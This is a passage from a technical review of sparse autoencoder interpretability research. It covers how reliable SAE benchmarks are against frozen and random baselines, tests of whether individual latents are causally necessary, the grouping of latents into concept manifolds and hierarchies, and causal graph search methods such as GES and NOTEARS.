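| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did best of the three at probing but worst at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE only at editing. The frozen encoder was much harder to interpret, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across both models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and constrained SAEs, with three seeds each. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. So in about a third of the probing and editing comparisons, full training had no clear advantage over leaving part of the SAE random or nearly random.

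The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature has a similarity to it of about 0.1 (an angle of 84°). If training moves that direction 37° towards the feature, the angle falls to 47° and the similarity rises to 0.68, just below the usual cut-off for a match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction starting within 37° of a given feature is less than 1 in $10^{315}$, which rules out exact matches but still allows useful partial ones.

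A limit of 18° is a stricter test, because a direction can then reach a similarity of only about 0.4 with a given feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. With the directions fixed, editing dropped to 0.55. Learning the directions does improve editing on this layer, but a small amount of learning is enough for most of the score.

A more basic limitation of interpretability scoring and sparse probing is that neither uses the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, David Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B so that latents had each other's directions. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the probing score, with five latents, at 0.86. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. The frozen decoder's good probing result is therefore less surprising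 than it looks, because probing tests only the encoder, which was fully trained.

Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights and the same L0. It reached 0.74 for probing and 0.69 for interpretability. The trained SAE did better on both, so its encoder had learned something these scores can detect. But the random SAE also scored far above 0.5, the score for guessing. There are thousands of random latents to choose from, and some will happen to fire more often on French text or sports news than on other text.

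The editing results on the other layers are hard to interpret for a different reason. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the chosen one. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.53, and one frozen version that explained none of the variance still scored 0.49. These similar scores mainly show that the edits seldom worked for any SAE. The same is true of layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAEs scored 0.51.

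These experiments show that good results on the usual scores don't establish that a dictionary is good. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs. If a score can't separate a good dictionary from a bad one, equal scores are no evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. For example, TopK SAEs recovered far more features than other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage is therefore limited to artificial data. The advantage may also carry over to real models without showing up in these scores.

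### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random copy. The first had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second was randomised in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. The third was the Pythia model before training.

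As a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word had a different input each time it appeared. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated that latent.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. The random networks' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to those of the trained networks than to those of the control. Heap and colleagues repeated a subset of the experiments with SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

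A random network still contains something to find, because it receives real text. Suppose that an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, $x=\sum_j c_jf_j$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=\sum_j c_j\,(Wf_j)$$

The coefficients are the same and only the directions have changed. An SAE could therefore recover properties of individual tokens from a network that has learned nothing. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser than they are. In small tests, Heap and colleagues found that even Gaussian noise was easier to reconstruct with few latents after it passed through a random two-layer network. They leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

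The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference, because a description such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and predicts a single-token latent's activations well.

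Other experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish them by interpretability scores in a one-layer model, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more of the board position from a trained chess model than from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a random GPT-2 and found that agreement between seeds also distinguished trained from random networks, so repeatability can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

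Heap and colleagues also narrowed their own claim. They titled the first version of their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. In the later version, they say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, but that average interpretability scores don't establish this.

### How precise are the scores?

Many papers report a new SAE design as better on the basis of small differences. Chanin measured how large a difference has to be by running each score five times on the same SAE, with a different seed for the scoring procedure each time. If the five results have a standard deviation of $s$, the smallest difference between two single runs that counts as reliable at the 95% level is

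$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both runs are noisy, and 2.78 allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
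| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully. In the older version with a single latent, a difference below 0.035 could come from scoring noise alone. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and trained SAE differed by 0.03. This noise may be part of why probing fails to separate the two.

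SCR and TPP have a more serious problem. Both scores can fall as an SAE trains, so a researcher who relied on them could prefer a half-trained SAE to the finished one. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. When the test deleted 50 or more latents, both scores declined for all four SAEs. At the usual setting of 10 latents, TPP improved slightly, but SCR still declined for both BatchTopK SAEs.

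The choice of seed can also change which SAE looks best. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for each SAE. On nine of the scores, including single-latent probing and the usual versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant came out best for each seed. This would happen 38% of the time if a score carried no information about the variants, so it doesn't prove the scores are faulty. A more informative analysis of where the variation came from found that the choice of variant reliably affected only seven scores: four basic measures (such as reconstruction error), sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. But the variants may have been almost equally good, in which case even a perfect score would have shown little difference between them.

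To check whether the scores measure the right thing, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to build artificial versions of three of the tests and compared their results with GT-MCC for 35 trained SAEs. Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the SAEs, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For sparse probing with 16 latents, the correlation with GT-MCC was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. For TPP with 10 latents deleted, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, an SAE given the true directions and strengths scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

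Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, but its scores would not have revealed a poor one. In tests of single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier that uses 16 latents can detect a feature even if no single latent represents it well.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable score in the collection. Across four deliberately different SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, sae-probes scores differed by five to seven times the noise between training checkpoints, compared with 1.8 times for automated interpretability. But sae-probes also doesn't use the decoder, so the SAE with shuffled directions got the same score as the original. It can help researchers compare encoders, but they need another test for the directions.

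### Does the model use individual latents?

RAVEL is the only one of the six scores that checks the model's answers after an edit, but it edits whichever group of latents works best together, so it doesn't show whether any particular latent matters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested latents one at a time in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They chose latents tied to a single word or word fragment so that the expected effect was clear. For example, if a latent represents the token "Paris", deleting it should make the model less likely to produce "Paris".

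The deletion subtracts only the latent's contribution $z_jd_j$ from the activation. Cho and colleagues then measured the change in the token's logit, the score the model computes for each token before converting scores to probabilities. They tested seven combinations of models and public SAEs, with 208 layers in total. In 178 of these layers, deleting single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than deleting other latents of similar strength.

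Cho and colleagues had selected the latents by how closely their directions resembled a token's embedding, and subtracting such a direction might lower the token's logit even if the SAE had found nothing special. To check this, they compared the latents with others whose directions were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

Many of the effects were small, however. If the other logits stay the same, lowering a logit by 0.1 cuts the token's odds by about 10%. The logit changed by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers, but for only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the sample. On Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter, but early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more.

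The results depended on the SAE as well as the model. For Gemma-3-1B, deletions had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection and in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs. A latent may therefore appear unnecessary because of how that SAE divides up the information. Another latent may carry much of the same information and make up for the loss.

Cho and colleagues report an even larger contrast with the Llama Scope collection. After a deletion, the token kept roughly its previous rank among the model's candidates at the same layer in 96% to 98% of cases with Llama Scope, compared with 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope SAEs on the Gemma-2 models. But the Llama Scope SAEs belong to different language models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the SAEs and how much from the models.

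In one physics model, the latents that people could name were almost entirely different from the latents that mattered. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studied PolarBERT, a network trained on simulated events from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises the light from each event in 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from. An SAE with 1,024 latents reconstructed the summaries almost perfectly, with an explained variance of 0.99.

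The researchers accepted a name for a latent only if it passed tests on new events and still worked when they compared events with similar brightness, number of light pulses and direction. One latent that passed responded to bright events with little noise and distinguished them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91. Similar latents appeared in all four SAE seeds.

Yet the direction head hardly used it. Deleting the latent increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that fired equally often. Replacing the whole summary with its average, by contrast, changed the estimate by 56°. Deleting all 194 latents that were less active in noisier events also had almost no effect in three of the four SAEs. In the fourth, the group included a latent that was essential for reconstruction, and the estimate changed by about 10°.

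Deleting a different latent increased the error by 15° on bright events with little noise. Its average activity rose with the amount of light, but it didn't separate bright events from dim ones reliably enough to pass the naming tests. Raising its value above normal made the estimates worse, as lowering it did. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the direction head needs this latent near its usual value to work properly, but doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. A large effect from deleting a latent therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses the concept the latent seems to represent.

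Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then left PolarBERT unchanged and trained a new component on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. Deleting the named latent raised the predicted error by about 36% (after adding one degree to each prediction), and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. The same latent was irrelevant to one output and important to another, so a test of whether a model uses a latent applies only to the outputs that researchers measure. In a language model, a latent that seems unnecessary on ordinary web text could still matter for a task that the text doesn't include.

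## Can grouping the latents reveal structure that single ones miss?

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. If a model represents such a concept as a curve or surface in activation space, an SAE needs several latents to cover it, and none of them shows the whole shape. Researchers therefore look for groups of latents that together represent one concept.

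Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these curves and surfaces manifolds. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the day or the temperature. The model's activations formed smooth shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the day names in the output changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the circle. This experiment changed the activations directly, so it doesn't show whether an SAE recovers the circle.

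### Three ways to cover a circle

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, one small group $S$ of latents reproduces every point $x$ on the manifold to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{j\in S} z_j(x)\,d_j\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The group may have at most $k$ latents, where $k$ is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so $k$ is 2. Two perpendicular latents can serve as its horizontal and vertical coordinates if the SAE's bias shifts the circle so that neither coordinate is ever negative. Without that shift, covering the circle takes at least three latents.

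In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. For the days of the week, the SAE has seven latents, and only one fires on any given day. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches. One might fire on Monday and Tuesday, another from Tuesday to Thursday and a third at the weekend. Several fire on each day, but no two or three of them account for the whole circle. Bhalla and colleagues call both patterns "tiling".

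The sparsity penalty favours shattering over capture, because shattering needs only one active latent per token and capture needs two. Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal encoder achieves capture if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span the right space, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so the limit is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced weekday latents are 51° apart, which gives neighbours a similarity of 0.62, so a dictionary that already tiles the circle can't meet the condition.

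To see which of the three occurs, Bhalla and colleagues first made artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four shapes present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations. As they raised the number of active latents, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. This test is easier than one on a language model because the shapes had almost no need to overlap. They need 126 dimensions in total, counting a line segment as one dimension, and the activations had 128.

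Five SAE designs were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, the most useful remaining latent was added at each step. The explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents far exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Inspecting one of these latents alone would reveal little about how the model represents years.

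### Could two runs disagree and both be right?

Manifolds could explain why repeated runs return different latents. Suppose one run covers the weekday circle with three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another run uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets can reconstruct every point on the circle. But no latent in one set has a similarity above 0.5 to any latent in the other, so none counts as reappearing under the usual cut-off of 0.7. Bhalla and colleagues argue that much of the instability in SAEs could arise this way, from different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

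A flat circle can explain only some of the disagreement, however. If each run covers the circle with seven evenly spaced latents, the runs can be misaligned by at most half a step, or 26°. Even then, the closest latents have a similarity of 0.90, so every latent has a match. Latents with no counterpart would have to come from shapes that bend through many dimensions, from runs that give a shape different numbers of latents, or from some other cause.

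Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs. The decoder directions agreed only weakly, but on activations from one manifold, the latents' values gave very similar pictures of where each point lies. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it because, as they note, any SAE with a good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations. SAEs that reconstruct the same points well should therefore give similar shapes, whichever latents they use.

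### From latents to groups

Even if the shape survives, someone has to find out which of the tens of thousands of latents cover it. The usual method treats the latents as the nodes of a graph:

1. Choose which latents to include, usually by leaving out those that fire very rarely or almost always.
2. Compute a similarity for every pair.
3. Keep only the stronger links.
4. Divide the graph into groups, and discard the smallest.

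The choice of similarity determines which latents can end up together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures. The table shows what each would give for seven weekday latents that never fire together:

| Measure | What it compares | Value for two weekday latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Their directions | From 0.62 for neighbouring days to −0.90 for the most distant |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one fires when the other does | 0, as for many unrelated pairs |
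| Correlation | Whether their strengths rise and fall together | Just below 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | How often they fire together, relative to chance | Minus infinity, because they never do |
| Ising coupling | Whether they fire together, given the state of all other latents | Negative |

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. In 2006, *Ising models for networks of real neurons* fitted it to recordings of 40 biological neurons and found that interactions between pairs predicted most of the activity of larger groups. For an SAE, let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active latents is

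$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. Given the states of all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

The Ising model separates direct links from indirect ones. Suppose a latent for weather reports fires on 10% of inputs. Latents for temperature and wind each fire on half of those inputs and on 1% of the rest, and have no other connection. Temperature and wind then fire together seven times as often as chance predicts, with a correlation of 0.39. But among weather reports alone, they fire together exactly as often as chance predicts. The Ising model therefore gives them a coupling of zero with each other and a coupling of 1.15 each with the weather latent.

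This works only if the common cause has its own latent. If the SAE had no weather latent, temperature and wind would appear to be directly linked.

Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect for rare latents. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, a million tokens should contain about 0.01 joint firings, so seeing none is no evidence that the latents exclude each other. It takes 300 million tokens for the expected number to reach three, which is enough to make zero surprising. Negative couplings are therefore easier to find between common latents, or in text that mentions the concept often.

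TopK SAEs cause a further problem because exactly $k$ latents are active on each input, so the states of all the others determine whether a given latent is active. The model therefore fits best if every coupling is large and negative, whatever the latents represent. Bhalla and colleagues limited this effect by penalising the couplings, and they set the strength of the penalty with an extended version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). On real activations they used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents only on average.

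### What the groups contained

Bhalla and colleagues tested the five measures on three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, days and temperature. They used labelled data to pick the three latents that best represented each manifold, then checked whether latents from the same manifold were more similar to one another than to the rest. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly, while decoder cosine similarity and correlation failed. Conditional co-activation would be zero under pure shattering, so its success suggests that the chosen latents often fired together. The test used only nine latents, too few to rank the measures with any confidence.

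They then grouped the 32,768 latents of an SAE without using labels. The method linked latents by the absolute value of their couplings, so latents that exclude each other counted as much as latents that fire together. It kept groups whose values varied mainly along a few dimensions. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which they had already identified from labelled data. They do not name the days of the week, their standard example, among the recovered groups. The method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represented how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

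On the artificial data, grouping recovered all eight types of shape, and the couplings separated the shapes most clearly when 8 to 16 latents were active. Shapes are harder to recover under dilution, because some couplings within a group are positive and others negative, and the groups have no clear boundaries. Real SAEs seem to be diluted in this way, so Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as an unreliable workaround until researchers have tools for finding shapes directly.

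Overlaps between latents can also reveal concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens on which pairs of latents in a Gemma-2-2B SAE both fire. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs about sorting, and they overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". A simple description fitted 31% of the overlaps well, compared with 1% to 4% of the sets of tokens on which only one of the two latents fired. But some overlaps had no apparent meaning, even though the two latents fired together 18 times as often as chance predicts. Frequent joint firing therefore doesn't establish that a group of latents represents something.

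### How much depends on the settings?

Every step of the grouping involves a choice that can change the result. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used groups of latents to find out what a chat model might learn from examples of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers linked the 1% of latent pairs with the highest normalised mutual information and discarded groups with fewer than four latents, which left 814 groups. Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs produces a dense graph even if all the latents fire at random. With 10,000 latents, the top 1% is about 500,000 links, or about 100 per latent.

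A fixed cut-off avoids this, but researchers have to choose its value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied an SAE with 384 latents on a driving model. It kept the 258 latents that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, linked pairs with a correlation above 0.35, and treated every connected set of at least three latents as a group. The temperature and wind latents in the earlier example would pass this cut-off despite having no direct connection. Connected sets can also form chains in which the latents at the two ends have nothing in common.

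Most studies instead use community detection, which looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. The Louvain and Leiden algorithms usually do this by maximising a score called modularity:

$$Q=\sum_g\left[\frac{W_g}{T}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_g}{2T}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the links inside group $g$, $K_g$ is the sum of its members' link weights, and $T$ is the total weight of all links in the graph. The resolution $\gamma$ controls the size of the groups. Suppose a graph has 10,000 links of equal weight, including one between every pair of the seven weekday latents and one between every pair of the twelve month latents. If only one link joins the two sets, modularity at the usual resolution of 1 is higher when they form one group. The resolution must be above 3.5 to keep them apart.

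Real graphs produce both sensible and mixed groups. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found a group of 11 latents for the programming language C++ with one similarity measure. With a different measure, it found a group of 24 that combined the names "Allen" and "Adams".

Which latents count as similar also depends on the unit of text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) counts a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold specific to that latent. It then combines sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Two latents count as similar if both appear in a large share of the units that contain either one. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may never fire on the same token but still count as similar at the paragraph level, because they appear in many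 of the same paragraphs.

Winnicki and colleagues built their graph from a biology textbook, after removing latents that also responded to history and geology textbooks. Latents from the same chapter ended up close together. They didn't use chapter labels to arrange the graph, but they chose latents partly for being concentrated in particular chapters, which may have produced some of this structure.

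### Groups with parents and children

Some researchers look for hierarchies, such as a general latent for birds with more specific latents for chickens and owls below it. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, detect them in image models from how often one latent fires when another does. If $A_{jp}$ is the strength of latent $j$ on image patch $p$, the link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

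$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p:\,i,j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\,j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}$$

Latent $i$ becomes a parent of $j$ if this weight exceeds a threshold, which means that $i$ is nearly always active when $j$ is strongly active. Wittenmayer and colleagues use patches rather than whole images because "field" and "cow" often occur in the same image without one being a kind of the other. In a user study of about 1,000 latents, five people judged each latent, and participants generally found the relationships accurate.

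Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used this method to compare six types of SAE with about 6,100 latents each. They set the threshold at 0.9 and removed latents with hundreds of children, which tend to be active on almost everything. They also removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. For the image model CLIP, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

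| SAE type | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Parents are more general than children, but their strengths are inconsistent |
| EWG-SAE (fixed, separate groups of latents) | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | Parents are not clearly more general than children |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | Deepest hierarchy, and children often fire with their parents |
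| H-SAE (built-in two-level tree) | 6,137 | 0 | Parents are usually more specific than children |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | Empty graph |

The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, explaining about 94% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK. Its graph was empty, probably because once the SAE has subtracted the contribution of a latent such as "bird", little remains for a similar one such as "chicken" to explain, so the two rarely fire together. On the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B, two of three seeds produced a single parent with its children, and the third produced nothing. An empty graph is therefore poor evidence that the model has no hierarchy. When Grandien and colleagues changed the similarity measure, they got a graph for CLIP, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents.

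Even the better hierarchies showed a mild form of feature absorption. The parent latent still fired along with its child, but in many groups it fired more weakly when the child fired more strongly.

Some of the links reflect the model rather than the world. The deepest hierarchy grouped swimming pools with billiard tables under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. This may be a correct result if the aim is to describe the model.

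Zhang and colleagues tested hierarchies against labels that are nested by definition. For example, every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". They examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. Among the latents that fire on at least 70% of the tokens with a given label, they chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. Of 58,104 nested pairs of labels, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, the latents chosen for the two labels fired on the same set of tokens, and in 29% neither set contained the other. The latents seemed to represent something close to "this letter near the start of the word", which puts "tw" under "w" instead of "t".

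The results without labels were better but covered few latents. Zhang and colleagues gave each latent a parent by the same 70% rule. When the parent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were real category relations, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But 87% of latents had a parent that fired more often, so only about 9% of latents had a convincing category relation with their parent.

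Hierarchies can also appear where none exists. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made of overlapping clusters of points with no hierarchy. The latents for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, while coverage in the other direction was 70% to 73%. The arrangement of the clusters was enough to produce this difference, which looks like a parent containing its child. A hierarchy graph therefore needs a null baseline, such as the number of links that the same method finds in data without a hierarchy.

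The SAE's sparsity matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that the chance of a parent firing along with its child rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as L0 increased. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore link the same two concepts in a denser SAE but not in a sparse one.

### Do the groups come back?

If different runs describe the same shapes with different latents, groups should be more repeatable than single latents. These studies made several checks, but none of them tested that directly:

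| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues, on manifolds | SAE design | Individual latents and their values on known manifolds, but not the discovered groups |
| Bhalla and colleagues, on post-training | Halves of the data | Whether an effect had the same sign in both halves, with the groups held fixed |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | Correlation cut-off | Number, size and consistency of groups |
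| *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) | Graph settings, with one seed | Which latents were grouped together |
| Grandien and colleagues | Three seeds, thresholds and similarity measure | Size and quality of the hierarchy |

Grandien and colleagues came closest. Their TopK hierarchies had 2,120 latents on average, with a standard deviation of only 42 across seeds, and they conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to SAE training. But a stable number of latents doesn't show that the hierarchies contain the same concepts, since two runs could each produce 225 parents with their children and have none in common.

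*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* did check which latents stayed together. It built a small co-occurrence graph for each of 2,048 latents and grouped latents with similarly structured graphs. It then measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. This index requires the same latents in both groupings, so researchers can't apply it directly to SAEs from different seeds. They could instead group each SAE's latents separately, then compare the inputs that activate each group or the subspaces their directions span.

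Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same subspace recur across runs, which gives some reason to expect that a second search would find the same small groups. It doesn't show that one would, because that subspace is far larger than the plane containing a weekday circle.

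## Can search recover which features influence which?

Groups of latents show which features go together, but not which features influence others. When a language model answers a question in several steps, researchers would like a graph with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects. Some try to infer these arrows from recorded activations alone, while others change parts of the model and measure the downstream effects.

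### Searching for a graph

The usual target is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Every link in a DAG has a direction, unlike the links in a co-activation graph. There are 25 possible DAGs on three variables, 29,281 on five and about $4\times10^{18}$ on ten. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would take more than 130 years to check every ten-variable DAG. For 64 variables, the number of possible DAGs is around $10^{685}$.

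Search methods therefore score a graph and improve it step by step. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), here with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus noise that follows a bell curve. Each extra arrow then adds one parameter, and with 300 data points it raises the score if it removes more than about 1.9% of the unexplained variance of the variable it points to.

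The standard method is greedy equivalence search (GES):

1. Start with no connections.
2. Add the connection that raises the score most, and repeat until no addition raises it.
3. Remove connections in the same way until no removal raises the score.

In the earlier example of latents for weather reports, temperature and wind, the last two are related only through weather. Each has a correlation of 0.62 with weather, and they have a correlation of 0.39 with each other. GES first connects weather to one of them and then to the other. Adding a link between temperature and wind would then explain nothing new, and the penalty would lower the score, so GES leaves it out. Removing either of the first two links would also lower the score, so the search stops.

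The search has found the right links, but it can't determine all their directions. Four graphs connect three variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ in a row:

| Graph | $A$ and $C$ overall | $A$ and $C$ once $B$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| $A\to B\to C$ | Related | Unrelated |
| $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ | Related | Unrelated |
| $A\leftarrow B\to C$ | Related | Unrelated |
| $A\to B\leftarrow C$ | Unrelated | Related |

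The first three graphs imply exactly the same independences, which makes them Markov equivalent. BIC gives them the same score however much data there is, so only the fourth can be distinguished from the others. The 25 DAGs on three variables fall into 11 of these equivalence classes, and GES searches among classes instead of single graphs. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) explains that GES finds the correct class in the limit of unlimited data if the score and the data meet certain conditions. In the weather example, GES would report two links without arrowheads.

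### Continuous methods

NOTEARS, a method from 2018, replaces the yes-or-no choice of arrows with a table of weights $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to predict each variable from the others, with a penalty on large weights and one constraint:

$$h(W)=\operatorname{tr}\left(e^{W\circ W}\right)-d=0$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables and $W\circ W$ contains the squared weights. The trace adds up every route through the graph that returns to its starting point, so $h$ is zero only if there are no loops. For two variables with weights $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, $h=2\cosh(ab)-2$, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. DAGMA, from 2022, uses a different function for the same purpose:

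$$h(W)=-\ln\det(sI-W\circ W)+d\ln s$$

With two variables and $s=1$, this is $-\ln(1-a^2b^2)$, which is also zero only if $a$ or $b$ is.

Both methods return a single DAG. They can choose one from the equivalence class only because they make an extra assumption, typically that the noise has the same variance in every variable. Suppose $Y=X+\text{noise}$, and both $X$ and the noise have a variance of 1, so $Y$ has a variance of 2. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ leaves an unexplained variance of 1 for each variable, or 2 in total. The reverse arrow leaves 2 for $Y$ and 0.5 for $X$, or 2.5 in total, so the method picks the correct direction, which has the smaller total. But if someone records $X$ in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 100. The total is then 101 for the correct arrow and 52 for the reverse, so the method picks the wrong one.

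This is a serious problem for SAE latents because their scale is arbitrary, and rescaling a latent can reverse an arrow in the recovered graph. Fixing the length of every latent's direction at 1 removes the ambiguity in scale, but it doesn't make the noise equally strong in every latent.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

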